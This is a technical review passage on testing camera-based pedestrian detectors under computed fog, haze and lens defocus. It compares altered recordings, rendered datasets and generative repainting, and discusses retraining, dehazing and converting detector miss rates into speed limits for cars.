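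This is good evidence that the layered program can replace slower, more expensive software for that task. But software produced all the defocused images, so the comparison cannot reveal effects of a real lens that both programs omit. Correlation also does not measure consistent differences in error size, so it could be perfect even if every error under one program were twice as large as under the other.

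The task is also very different from pedestrian detection. A surface-normal network predicts a surface direction for every pixel, and a blurred edge changes some of these predictions slightly, but a pedestrian detector can miss a whole person when the score of one box drops below the threshold. The 0.80 is therefore not an estimate of the share of missed pedestrians that a defocus test would predict correctly.

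Kar and colleagues also checked whether predicted depth could replace known depth. They altered 1,280 images of digitally scanned rooms using each kind of depth, and the network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. This is encouraging for testers who have only single photographs, but the result may not hold for streets, which are much deeper than rooms.

Their results for seven surface-normal models suggest that depth may matter less for ranking. The models ranked in the same order under uniform and depth-aware alterations. With After Effects, only the top two swapped places. But these models differed widely, and seven similar pedestrian detectors would be harder to rank.

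*DiffPhysCam* (2025) presents a camera simulator and compares its defocus with real photographs, but does not test a detector. The researchers photographed a slanted edge between black and white and measured the distance over which the brightness dropped. They then built a virtual copy of the setup and adjusted the blur strength to match the photographs. Even then, the simulated distance was off by an average of 18% with Gaussian blur and 25% with a uniform disc. The simulation did put the different amounts of defocus in the right order.

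The Gaussian fitted better, although the disc follows more directly from lens geometry. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) argues that neither shape accurately represents blur from real lenses. A 25% error in a blur disc 6.5 pixels wide is about 1.6 pixels, which hardly matters for a pedestrian 300 pixels tall but could matter for one 50 pixels tall.

*Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection* is more relevant to car cameras. It tested six detectors at several levels of lens defocus on raw images of pedestrians and cars up to 100 metres away, to find how sharp the camera must be for detection at each distance. The relationship between blur and detection was much more complex than earlier studies had found, so one measured edge is probably not enough to validate a simulation for a whole street.

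Testers still need a direct comparison of the same pedestrians under real and computed defocus. Makers of real defocus datasets typically photograph each scene several times with different lens openings. A tester could do this with mannequins or people standing still, then add computed blur to the sharp photograph to match the blurred one. Running a detector on both blurred versions would show how many people it misses in each and how many it misses in both. Moving the sensor instead of changing the lens opening would imitate a fault in a car camera more closely.

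### When a failure comes from the simulation

A detector may react to flaws in the altered image, such as halos from depth errors, instead of to haze or defocus. The fog chamber results strengthen this concern, because the detector's performance dropped much more in computed fog than in real fog with the same people, scene and camera.

The usual reply is that some failures matter even if the simulation is imperfect. Suppose a detector gives a woman a score of 0.90 in the original image and 0.30 after a blur too slight to notice. A real lens might not produce exactly those pixels, but a second recording of the same street would also differ slightly from the first because of small changes in focus, noise or compression. If such a small change can lower her score by 0.60, the original detection was not safe, even with a score of 0.90.

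The reply is convincing for slight changes that a camera could plausibly produce, but less so for stronger ones, because heavy haze can leave too little of a person visible for any detector to find. Even an image that looks natural to people may still be a poor test, because a flaw in the simulation could accidentally act like an adversarial perturbation, which people may not notice.

Testers can check for this by first running the whole program, including any image conversion and compression, with the severity set to zero. If the woman's score drops, the processing caused it, not the blur. They can then replace the disc with a Gaussian of similar width, shift the image by one pixel or reduce the contrast slightly. If her score falls sharply under most of these changes, the detector is probably fragile in that scene. If it does so only under one program's blur, a flaw in that program is more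 likely.

Even when a weakness is genuine, a tester can't estimate how often it will cause failures on the road without knowing how often each level of haze or defocus occurs, how far away people are when it does, and how accurate the simulated loss is. Suppose 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog of a certain density, and simulated fog of that density makes the detector miss an additional 30% of people. This would add 0.3 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If the simulation overstates the loss by 60%, as it did in the chamber, the correct figure is about 0.19 points.

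Dividing every simulated loss by 1.6 would not solve the problem, because the right divisor ranged from about 1.4 to 2 in the chamber, depending on what people carried, and was measured with only one detector, one camera and one scene. The estimate also depends on the 1% figure for foggy encounters. If the car operates somewhere with twice as much fog, the added misses double, even if the simulation is perfect.

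## Rendered driving datasets and altered recordings compared

A rendered dataset is a collection of labelled images that a computer-graphics engine produced. The engine stores the position of every object, so the labels and distances are exact. A tester can also move a person, change their coat or add fog, then render the street again. Of these changes, an altered recording allows only the added fog, but it shows real people filmed with a real camera.

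### How an engine makes a labelled street

Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced Virtual KITTI in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*. The dataset recreates five of KITTI's recorded drives in the game engine Unity. They placed 3D car models at the positions given in KITTI's labels and took the camera's path from KITTI's satellite-navigation data. They added trees, buildings and side roads by hand, and adjusted a virtual sun until the shadows resembled those in the recording. Each street took one person about a day.

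The engine renders each frame four times. The first pass produces the picture and the second produces the depth map. The third paints each object in its own flat colour, so a program can extract its exact outline. The fourth records how far the content of each pixel has moved since the previous frame. A desktop computer ran all four passes at five to eight frames a second, whereas the Cityscapes annotators needed more than an hour and a half for each image.

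Gaidon and colleagues then rendered the same drives with fog, rain, different lighting and a rotated camera. Each foggy frame therefore has a matching clear frame, as in an altered recording. They also used the fog formula to calculate how visible each car was, so an evaluator can separate the cars that are too faint to see from the rest.

They ran two tracking programs, which link a detector's boxes from frame to frame, on both versions. The tracking score, which falls with missed cars, false boxes and confused identities, dropped in fog from 82.2% to 37.0% for one program and from 86.0% to 28.6% for the other. The share of boxes that were correct stayed at 99%, so nearly all of the loss came from missed cars.

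Virtual KITTI has labels only for cars, so these losses can't be used to estimate how many pedestrians a detector would miss. Gaidon and colleagues left pedestrians for later because they are harder to animate.

The losses also depend on the engine. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) kept the streets and movements but used a newer version of Unity with more realistic light and materials. With the same detector and tracker, the loss in fog rose from 72.8 to 79.6 points, while the loss in rain fell from 29.8 to 16.5. Cabon and colleagues warn that the two versions produce weather too differently for a close comparison. Testers should therefore be just as careful with a loss measured in one engine's rain.

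### What a tester can change

Recorded datasets contain only what people happened to be doing. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) observed that most of these datasets show people in ordinary walking poses on pavements, and used synthetic people to cover rare and dangerous situations. A rendering engine can show someone kneeling in the road, or keep the person standing and lower the camera from the car's roof to its windscreen.

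Rendering also lets a tester change one property at a time. For example, a tester could combine five distances, four coats, three backgrounds and five fog densities into 300 scenes. At Virtual KITTI's speed, a computer would render them in about a minute. With recordings, the tester would have to find people who differ only in their coats.

Few public datasets are organised like this. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to produce *SHIFT*, a dataset of 2.5 million labelled frames with exact depth. They varied the time of day, cloud, rain, fog and the number of vehicles, and put 100, 200 or 400 pedestrians on each map. But most sequences have fixed weather and a random starting situation, so the clear and foggy frames show different people in different places. In a smaller set, the weather changes gradually from clear to foggy and back during the drive. These sequences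 show roughly when a detector starts to fail, although the street changes at the same time.

SHIFT sets fog density on CARLA's own scale of 0 to 100. Light fog is 30 and heavy fog is 90, and the cloud cover increases too. To convert a setting into visibility, a tester could place black boards at several distances and find where their contrast with the horizon sky drops to 5%.

SYNTHIA, an older rendered dataset, is mainly useful for programs that label every pixel. Sun and colleagues count 9,000 images with pixel labels and 200,000 with bounding boxes, and note that its conditions change only in discrete steps, not continuously.

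Datasets made with commercial video games have more convincing people but give researchers less control. *MOTSynth* (2021) contains 1.3 million frames with 40 million labelled appearances of pedestrians, far more than any of the recorded datasets described earlier. However, Sun and colleagues point out that outsiders have little access to a game's low-level controls, which makes it difficult to set the weather precisely.

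### What rendering loses

An altered recording keeps real details such as the folds of a coat and the dirt on a wall, along with the camera's noise, compression and lens errors. The first version of Virtual KITTI, rendered in Unity, used the engine's standard materials for most surfaces and added no camera effects afterwards. Whether these differences matter depends on the detector.

The two trackers scored almost the same on the recorded drives and their copies (81.7% and 82.2% for one, 85.9% and 86.0% for the other), so Gaidon and colleagues concluded that the gap was small. But they had tuned each tracker's settings on every pair of videos to make the two scores high and close together. The result shows that such settings exist, but a tracker with settings chosen in advance might still score differently on the recordings and the copies.

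Training gives a stricter test. Cabon and colleagues trained a car detector on five recorded drives or on their rendered copies, then ran it with a tracker on seven other real drives:

| Training images | Tracking score on real drives | Share of cars found |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| First Virtual KITTI | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | 71.5% | 75.1% |

Better graphics closed about half of the gap. The streets and car positions were the same in all three sets, so most of the remaining 12-point gap probably comes from how the images look.

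Papers differ on whether rendered images of pedestrians can replace real ones for training. *MOTSynth* claims that they can do so completely in several situations. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022), which describes a pedestrian dataset made with the game Grand Theft Auto V, says that detectors trained only on synthetic images usually do not work well on real ones. *ParGANDA* (2023) also notes a drop in performance on real images in earlier work. These claims are compatible if performance on real images depends on the size and variety of the rendered set and on how much the real test images resemble it.

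Rendered images can still be useful for testing despite a gap in training. If a detector finds 10% fewer people in rendered images whether or not there is fog, the measured extra loss from fog could still be about right. But if the rendered people already score close to the detection threshold in clear air, a little fog will push many of them below it, and the test will overstate the loss.

Sun and colleagues tested the same detectors on SHIFT and on BDD100K's real images. The detectors' ranking and the general pattern of losses were similar, which they take as confirmation that SHIFT's results carry over. Their results for confidence were less similar. In SHIFT, the gap between a pixel-labelling network's confidence and its accuracy rose from 3.3% in clear daytime images to 48.8% in fog, while in BDD100K it was 9.6% in clear images and 9.7% in fog. BDD100K has very few foggy images, and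 they may show only thin fog, but SHIFT's figure is still not a sound basis for predicting how overconfident a network will be on a real foggy road.

Exact labels can also make a detector score differently on rendered and recorded images. Human annotators usually draw boxes slightly larger than the car, and a detector trained on their labels learns to do the same. Gaidon and colleagues found that such a detector's boxes overlapped the engine's exact boxes by 79% on average, and the human labels on the recorded drives by 86%. They attribute the difference mainly to inconsistent human labels. In a test that requires high overlap, a detector could therefore score lower on rendered images even if it found every person.

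### Which properties make a person hard to detect

In his master's thesis, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) used rendered people to look for the causes of missed detections. He examined 21 properties of people and scenes in KI Absicherung, a rendered German dataset with 145,518 test images, and compared many of them with the same properties in the 500 validation images of CityPersons. He tested six detectors, all designed before 2020, and counted only people within 50 metres who were not largely hidden behind someone else.

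In the rendered images, all six detectors got steadily worse as the fog increased. In the densest fog, the combined score for missed people and false boxes fell by more than half. The fog scale runs from 0 to 1 with no stated visibility distances, so the results don't show at what visibility fog becomes a concern.

The sharpness of a person's outline was one of the few properties with a strong effect in both datasets. Smajić measured it as how sharply the brightness changes at the edge between person and background. Among people with the weakest edges, the share detected fell by about 50% in both the rendered and the real images. Fog weakens this edge, which probably explains part of fog's effect.

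"Contrast to background" surprisingly had no visible effect, but this doesn't show that contrast between a person and their surroundings is unimportant. Smajić calculated the measure from how much the grey values vary within the person and within the background. For a person in a plain black coat against a plain white wall, it would be zero because neither surface varies, even though the person stands out clearly.

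In the rendered images, detectors found over 30% fewer of the brightest people, while in CityPersons a person's brightness made no clear difference. Smajić still counts brightness as a limiting factor because the rendered test set is so much larger. Its size is a good reason to trust the measurement, but the drop could be caused by the way the engine lights people in direct sun. Neither dataset gave him reason to list dark clothing as a particular problem in clear air.

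The study has two further limits. Smajić judged the effects by eye from correlation graphs, and many of the properties occur together. For example, distant people are also smaller, and a clear sky comes with hard shadows. He also trained the detectors on the rendered images first and then adjusted them to CityPersons, so he tested different versions of each network on the two datasets. Faster R-CNN's log-average miss rate was 51% on the rendered images and 61% on CityPersons, but this difference reflects the training and the difficulty of the scenes as well as the type of image.

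### Testing one detector on both kinds of image

To tell a weakness in the detector from a flaw in the rendered images, a tester can run one unchanged detector on clear rendered images and clear recordings, then add the same computed haze to both and run it again. The tester should compare people of similar pixel height and visibility, so that the scenes are about equally difficult. If haze makes the detector miss an additional 30% of people in pale coats in both kinds of image, the weakness is very likely in the detector. If the loss is 30% in the rendered images and 5% in the recordings, the tester should check the rendered coats before asking anyone to change the detector.

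Rendered and recorded images also need the same kind of depth map. *Synthetic Data Generation Framework, Dataset, and Efficient Deep Model* (2024), a study of whether pedestrians are about to cross, had a similar problem. CARLA supplied exact skeletons for its rendered people, but a program had to estimate the skeletons of real people. The researchers therefore ran the same program on the rendered people, so that both sets of skeletons had the same kind of errors. For haze, this means estimating depth by matching two rendered camera views, as for a recording, and using the engine's exact depth only to check the estimate.

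Such a check can show how much harm the depth errors do. Cabon and colleagues ran a stereo-matching program on Virtual KITTI 2, whose virtual cameras are 53 centimetres apart. In clear air, its estimates of the shift between the two views were wrong by about 1.1 pixels on average over the five drives. With KITTI's focal length of about 700 pixels, an error of that size would place a person 50 metres away at 44 or 59 metres. Haze added at β = 0.02 using those distances would leave the person with 42% or 31% of their contrast instead of 37%. The tester can run the detector on haze from the estimated depth and on haze from the exact depth, then count the people whose result changes.

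Testers can also use exact depth to find mistakes in the haze program. A grey board with a brightness of 0.2, standing 50 metres ahead in haze with β = 0.02 and an airlight of 0.8, should have a brightness of 0.58 in the hazy image after the tester undoes the file's encoding. If the tester moves the board to the edge of a 90-degree view but keeps its depth at 50 metres, the light travels 71 metres and the value should be 0.65. A program that still returns 0.58 has not converted depth into distance.

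For defocus, a tiny white lamp on a black background should turn into a disc of the calculated width. The engine can also render the street without the person, so the tester can compare what was behind them with the colours that the layered program guessed when it filled the hole in the wall's layer. A recording of a single moment doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't show what the person hid.

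A third possibility is to mix rendered and recorded data. *MixedPeds* (2017) inserted rendered people into recorded street video and used the result to train detectors, which did 5% to 13% better than general-purpose ones. A tester could use the same idea to put a person in a dark coat at exactly 50 metres on a real street. The street would keep its real textures, and the program could add haze to the person and the background together. But the inserted person would also need the recording's noise and slight blur, or the detector might respond to the join between the person and the background.

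### Repainting the weather

Generative models, which produce images from a description, can also add weather, along with the wet roads, soft shadows and glowing lamps that the haze equation leaves out. But no one sets the physical parameters, so "dense fog" in a description has no fixed visibility.

In *WEDGE*, Marathe, Ramanan and colleagues used OpenAI's 2022 image generator DALL-E 2 to create 3,360 whole traffic scenes in 16 kinds of weather and season. They had to draw the bounding boxes by hand because the generator supplies no labels. Faster R-CNN, trained on ordinary photographs, had an average precision of 33.5 for people in these images, compared with 69.5 on a test set of real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand.

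Further training on the generated images raised the detector's score on generated people to 54.7 but sharply lowered its score on real people, to 39.7. For trucks, the score on real images rose from 21.6 to 26.1. Marathe and colleagues found that the generated objects were visibly worse in the classes whose scores on real images fell, though they also mention the labels as a possible cause. Newer generators draw people far better, so the size of this gap is out of date. The result is still a good reason to check people separately, because an average over all objects could hide the problem.

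Newer models can start from a recording as well as a text. NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer, released in 2025, generates a video that follows a text description of the weather and a guide such as a depth map, edges or object outlines. Driving world models, which generate video of a whole drive, can take the positions of other road users as a guide. In both cases, a tester would hope to keep the original labels.

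The labels are valid only if the altered image still shows the people they mark. When a person is only 25 pixels tall, the model may turn them into a post, give them a pale coat or leave them out. If the person is gone and the detector returns no box, the detector is right, but the evaluator counts a miss. The model might also draw a person more clearly than the fog would allow, which would hide a weakness in the detector.

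To check whether the model removes people, a tester can first use it to repaint the recording in its original weather. If the detector now misses someone it found before, the model may be at fault. Human viewers should then compare the labelled boxes in the original and repainted versions, especially the small ones, without seeing the detector's results. A second detector is not enough to confirm that the person is still there, because the fog could make both detectors fail. The haze equation remains the better choice for measuring how much detection worsens at a known visibility, since it changes the brightness of each pixel but cannot remove anyone.

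### A dark-clothed person at 50 metres in fog

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a detector finds a person in dark clothes who is 50 metres away when the visibility is 150 metres. Each kind of test answers a different part of this question:

| Test | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Clean benchmark | Whether the detector finds such people in clear air | The effect of fog |
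| Altered recording | How many of the same real people it loses at a visibility of 150 metres | Whether real fog causes the same loss |
| Rendered scene | How the result changes with the coat, pose or background | Whether real people give the same result |
| Real fog recording | Whether it finds people in real fog through a real camera | Whether it would have found them in clear air |
| Track test | Whether the whole car stops for a dummy | The result for other people and, usually, in fog |

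Cameras have to match before the effects of fog can be compared across datasets. A person 1.75 metres tall at this distance is about 77 pixels tall in Cityscapes, assuming the same focal length of 2,200 pixels as earlier, but only 25 in KITTI and 22 in SHIFT. A detector could therefore pass on one dataset and fail on another even if the fog were the same. In a rendered scene, the tester can copy the resolution and field of view of the car's own camera.

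An altered recording contains a limited number of people suitable for a given test. If 60 people in the test images wear dark clothes and stand 45 to 55 metres away, and the detector misses 15 of them in the computed haze, the miss rate is 25% with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. A rendered scene can supply thousands of such people, and testers can change the background behind them to measure how much it affects the result. But thousands of copies of a few body models vary less than thousands of real pedestrians.

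Real fog recordings rarely include the exact visibility, so they are mainly useful here for checking whether the drop in detector performance on altered recordings is about the right size.

A track test includes everything that happens after detection. A car drives towards a moving dummy, and the testers record whether the car brakes in time. However, the standard tests are not run in fog. Up to 2025, the pedestrian-braking protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, required dry conditions and a visibility of more than 1 kilometre, which excludes fog by the international definition. The pedestrian-braking tests of NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, also exclude fog, rain and snow.

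A developer could run the test in natural or artificial fog, but would have to record the detector's boxes as well as whether the car stops. The car in the earlier example needs 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so its detector could miss the dummy at 50 metres, find it 1.5 seconds later and still leave enough room to stop. The developer would also need many runs. Even if the car stopped in five runs out of five, a failure rate as high as 45% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

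## From failures found to fixes

When a detector misses people in haze or defocus, its developer can retrain it on altered images, restore each image before detection, or have the car recognise the condition and slow down or stop. Retraining and restoration are meant to help the detector find more people, while slowing or stopping the car limits the harm when the detector misses someone.

### Retraining on altered images

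In their 2022 paper *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner retrained the detector YOLOv3 on its own failures in crowded scenes. They first trained it on about 10,000 photographs, then used another 5,000 to look for failures. They changed the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of these 5,000, then flipped, shifted and cropped them. If average precision on an altered image was at most 60% of its value on the original (30% in a stricter version), they added both images to the training set and trained the detector again. Other versions used adversarial images instead.

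| Test images | Score before | Gain after ordinary alterations | Gain after adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.5 | 26% | 27% |
| The 15 alterations from Michaelis and colleagues | 25.3 | 37% | 36% |
| Adversarial | 28.7 | 61% | 64% |

The gains are relative, so 26% raises the score on unaltered images from 43.5 to about 55. (The paper's summary labels this row as altered images, but the figures match its results for unaltered ones.)

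Retraining also gave the detector new photographs, which could have improved its scores on every kind of image. It is less clear whether the alterations became less harmful, because the rPC rose from 58% to about 63% but the loss in points grew from 18 to about 20. A control detector trained on the same extra photographs, unaltered, would have separated the effect of the new photographs from the effect of training on altered ones.

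A study from October 2026 provides a cleaner comparison, because both of its detectors learned from the same recordings. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained YOLOv5m to find drones in images taken from the ground. One version learned from clear images only and the other from equal shares of clear and foggy ones. These are some of their average precision scores, with the contrast column calculated from their fog formula:

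| β (not per metre) | Contrast left at image centre | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | 100% | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 5% | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 2% | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.8% | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The study had no depth maps, so its program used an assumed distance of about 44 units at the image centre and almost zero in the corners. Most of the drones are near the centre, where even the lightest fog removes nearly nine tenths of the contrast. In the thickest fog, black and white at the centre differ by less than one brightness step out of 255, so no training could help the detector find a drone there.

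Training on fog lowered the score on clear images by 9.1%. Much of this drop seems to come from less exact bounding boxes, because the score at 50% overlap fell by only 2%. But the detector also missed 10.4% of the drones in clear images, up from 8.1%.

Missing more pedestrians in clear air would matter for a car. If 1% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, even perfect detection in fog could lower the overall miss rate by at most one percentage point, and an extra 2.3 points of misses in clear air would outweigh that. A developer could keep both detectors and switch between them according to the visibility, as *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also suggests.

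### Testing the retrained detector

A detector trained on computed haze can improve on that haze by learning flaws in the simulation. For example, if errors in the depth maps leave a dark rim around people, the detector may learn that a dark rim means a person. This will raise its score on images from the same program, but people in real fog have no such rim. Levy Birkental and colleagues used the same program and the same ten fog levels for training and testing, so their results show that the detector learned to handle this fog, but not how it would perform in any other.

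Holding back some effects for the test helps only if they differ from those used in training. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not train on the 15 alterations they used for testing, but these include brightness and contrast changes, which their retraining images also contained. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) proposes a filter that removes alterations too similar to others, mainly to save time. A tester could use the same idea to choose which effects to hold back. Lens flare would be a poor choice for testing a detector trained on haze, because the crowd-counting models ranked almost the same under both.

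In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) retrained SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel, on images with many common alterations, including uniform fog. They then tested it on images from Virtual KITTI, whose weather was rendered by a different program. Retraining raised the overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain.

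The retraining images came from a street the network had not seen before, so the extra data may again have helped. But the score in clear weather rose much less, from 0.663 to 0.718, so the alterations probably produced most of the gain in fog and rain.

The final check should use real images. If retraining lowers the miss rate from 30% to 12% in the haze used for training, but only from 28% to 24% in haze from another program and from 26% to 25% in real fog, the detector has mostly learned the first program's haze. The developer should run this check rarely, because if they retrain and repeat it until the detector passes, they are in effect fitting the detector to those images too.

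### Removing haze before detection

Haze removal, or dehazing, reverses the haze equation. If the program knows A and t, it can recover the clear brightness as

R = (I − A·(1 − t)) / t.

Haze removal divides by the transmission t, which restores the contrast but multiplies the camera's noise by the same factor. At 50 metres and β = 0.02 per metre, t is 0.37, so the noise becomes 2.7 times as strong. The ratio of contrast to noise stays the same, so haze removal adds no information about the person, but it can make the image look more like the detector's training images.

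The program also has to estimate t, and a wrong estimate can damage a clear image. Suppose a coat has a brightness of 0.2 in clear air and A is 0.8, but the program estimates t as 0.7. The formula gives −0.06, which the program has to store as black. Any folds in the coat that also come out below zero are stored as the same black and disappear.

Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, measured this kind of harm. In their method, a small, fast detector first looks for regions that might contain objects. A haze-removal network called AOD-NetX then concentrates on those regions, and a larger detector searches the restored image. They compared it with AOD-Net, an earlier network that treats the whole image. With YOLOv5x as the final detector, the mean average precision was:

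| Processing before detection | Clear street images | Computed fog | Real haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.485 | 0.666 |
| AOD-Net | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.616 |
| AOD-NetX on selected regions | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.530 |

AOD-NetX did best in computed fog, but it lowered the score on clear images by 13%. Kumar and Chadha suggest that AOD-NetX, which was trained mainly on foggy images, distorts clear ones. They propose using it only when the haze exceeds a set level. Plain AOD-Net raised the score on clear images, even though they had no haze to remove, which suggests that it changed something else that helped the detector.

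More worryingly, both methods lowered the score in real haze, and they did so again with YOLOv8x as the final detector. Both networks were trained on Foggy Cityscapes, so the gains in simulated fog may not carry over to real fog.

In *PhysDNet* (2026), even the best haze remover recovered only 55% of the detection loss in computed fog at β = 0.06, or about 3 of 6 percentage points. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, reports that two methods with weak haze removal or unstable textures lowered average precision on drone images by 3 to 8 points. *Effects of haze and dehazing on deep learning-based vision models* reports little benefit from removing haze before detection, and unpredictable results.

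Where researchers have directly compared training detectors on foggy images with restoring the images, training has worked better. *FogDrive*, which labels only vehicles, found this for detectors on the road, and *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* found it for drones. In the drone study, restoration helped most when the detector had been trained only on clear images, so it is mainly an option for a developer who has bought a finished detector and cannot retrain it.

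Restoring defocused images also amplifies noise. A blur disc 6.5 pixels wide leaves 13% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, so restoring that contrast would make noise at that scale nearly eight times as strong. If the lens has permanently slipped out of focus, a workshop should refocus or replace the camera.

### From a curve of misses to a speed limit

Retraining can move the point at which a detector fails, but it doesn't eliminate failure. If the drone detectors needed a score of at least 0.40, the version trained on clear images would fail at the lightest fog level, while the one trained on fog would pass up to β = 0.09. A car's developer has to turn such a curve of scores against fog level into a rule about where and how fast the car may drive.

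The tester first plots misses against both β and distance, then chooses an acceptable miss rate. In this invented example, the limit is 1%, and the speeds follow from a one-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared:

| Visibility | β (per metre) | Misses stay below 1% up to | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.01 | 45 m | 68 km/h |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 30 m | 52 km/h |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22 m | 42 km/h |
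| 50 m | 0.06 | 12 m | 27 km/h |

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 independent people at the relevant distance and no misses. The 500 Cityscapes validation images probably do not contain enough people for every row of the table. The distances in the table also come from computed haze. In the fog chamber, computed fog overstated the loss, but the drone images in HazyDet do not rule out that it can also understate the loss. The developer should therefore check at least one row in real fog before relying on the table.

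For defocus, the limit could be a ratio of disc width to the person's height in the image. Suppose the detector works reliably as long as this ratio is at most 5%. With a disc 6.5 pixels wide, the person must then be at least 130 pixels tall. With the 6 mm lens described earlier, someone 1.7 metres tall reaches that size at 26 metres, which allows a speed of about 48 km/h.

### What the car has to measure

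To apply these limits, the car needs to know the visibility and the width of the blur while it is driving.

One way to estimate β is to compare similar objects at two distances. Suppose the difference in brightness between a white road line and the asphalt is 55% as large at 50 metres as at 20 metres. If the paint and the light are the same at both places, exp(−30·β) equals 0.55, so β is about 0.02 per metre. A visibility sensor on the car can measure the fog directly, but only around the car. If the car is entering a fog bank, the fog ahead may be much thicker.

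Defocus can distort a visibility estimate based on the contrast of near and far road lines. With a blur disc 6.6 pixels wide, a 12-centimetre line keeps its full contrast at 20 metres but only about 73% of it at 60 metres, so the program would report a visibility of about 380 metres even in perfectly clear air. The program should therefore also measure the width of nearby objects' edges, because defocus softens them while thin haze hardly affects them.

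*ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) uses a network to sort images into light, moderate and heavy haze, then chooses a haze remover for each. A monitor could sort images the same way, but a developer would need to define the groups in metres of visibility before assigning speeds to them. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a different kind of monitor, which alters each camera image during the drive and compares the driving commands before and after. A large difference is a useful warning that the driving program is unstable, but it does not measure how far the car can see.

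The monitor's errors reduce the permitted speed. If the true visibility can be as low as four fifths of the reading, the car has to treat a reading of 150 metres as 120. It also needs time to slow down, and at 50 km/h it travels 28 metres during a two-second measurement. Altered recordings can be used to test the monitor too, because the tester knows the β in each image and can count how often the monitor overstates the visibility. If the fog is thicker than any the developer has tested, the car should stop somewhere safe or hand over to the driver in good time.

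### One missed frame or a run of misses

At 50 km/h and 17 images a second, a car travels 0.8 metres from one image to the next. A single missed detection therefore hardly matters if the car is already tracking the person. The tracking program predicts where the person will be in the next image and can keep tracking them through a short gap in detections.

Suppose a detector misses each person in 20% of the images, at random. It would then miss a given person nine times in a row, or for about half a second, in about one of every two million sequences of nine images. But a detector that finds four people in every image and never finds the fifth has the same miss rate. Haze and defocus are more likely to cause this second pattern, because they persist from one image to the next.

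Tracking does not help with a person whom the detector has not yet found. If haze hides a man from the detector until the car is 30 metres away, the detector draws no box around him while the car approaches from 50 to 30 metres, which takes 1.4 seconds, or about 24 images. The car then needs 28 of the remaining 30 metres to stop. In Virtual KITTI's rendered fog, the scores of both tracking programs fell by more than half, so linking boxes over time did not make up for the missing ones.

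A tester should therefore apply the same β or focus error to every image in a sequence, and record the distance at which the detector first finds each person and keeps finding them. The tester should count runs of misses after that point separately.

### Testing the component and the whole car

The rest of the driving system also affects whether a detection error leads to a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a component and a complete system, though neither was a pedestrian detector. The component was the pixel-labelling network SegFormer. The complete system was DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. It had to keep its lane and control its speed in two simulators, on ten roads with five strengths of each alteration. SegFormer's scores below are averages over the five strengths.

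| Alteration | Pixel-labelling score | Completed drives, Udacity | Completed drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |

Defocus and fog lowered the component's score by almost the same amount, but in the Udacity simulator fog caused 23 failures in 50 drives and defocus caused only two. Snow hardly affected the labelling but caused 35 failures. A developer who tested only the component would have worried about the wrong alteration. The danger from fog and snow also differed between the two simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to how each models the car's movement.

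This comparison does not show how a component's errors affect the car, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are separate networks and SegFormer's labels are not used for steering. The same comparison between a pedestrian detector and the braking system that uses its output would be much more informative.

A car can also complete a drive but steer less steadily. With defocus in the Udacity simulator, the car's side-to-side movement in successful drives rose from 2.8% to 12.6% of the lane width. In tests on a different set of roads, retraining DAVE-2 on altered images raised its success rate from 14% to 57% in simulated fog and from 64% to 78% in clear weather. But retraining also made the steering less steady in clear weather, where side-to-side movement rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

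A whole-system test of pedestrian detection would add haze or defocus to each simulated camera image before the detector receives it, then record whether the car stops in time. The program that adds these effects must not delay the images, or the car might brake late because of the program and the tester would blame the haze. At 30 images a second, the program has 33 milliseconds for each image. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out one kind of blur that took 96 milliseconds.
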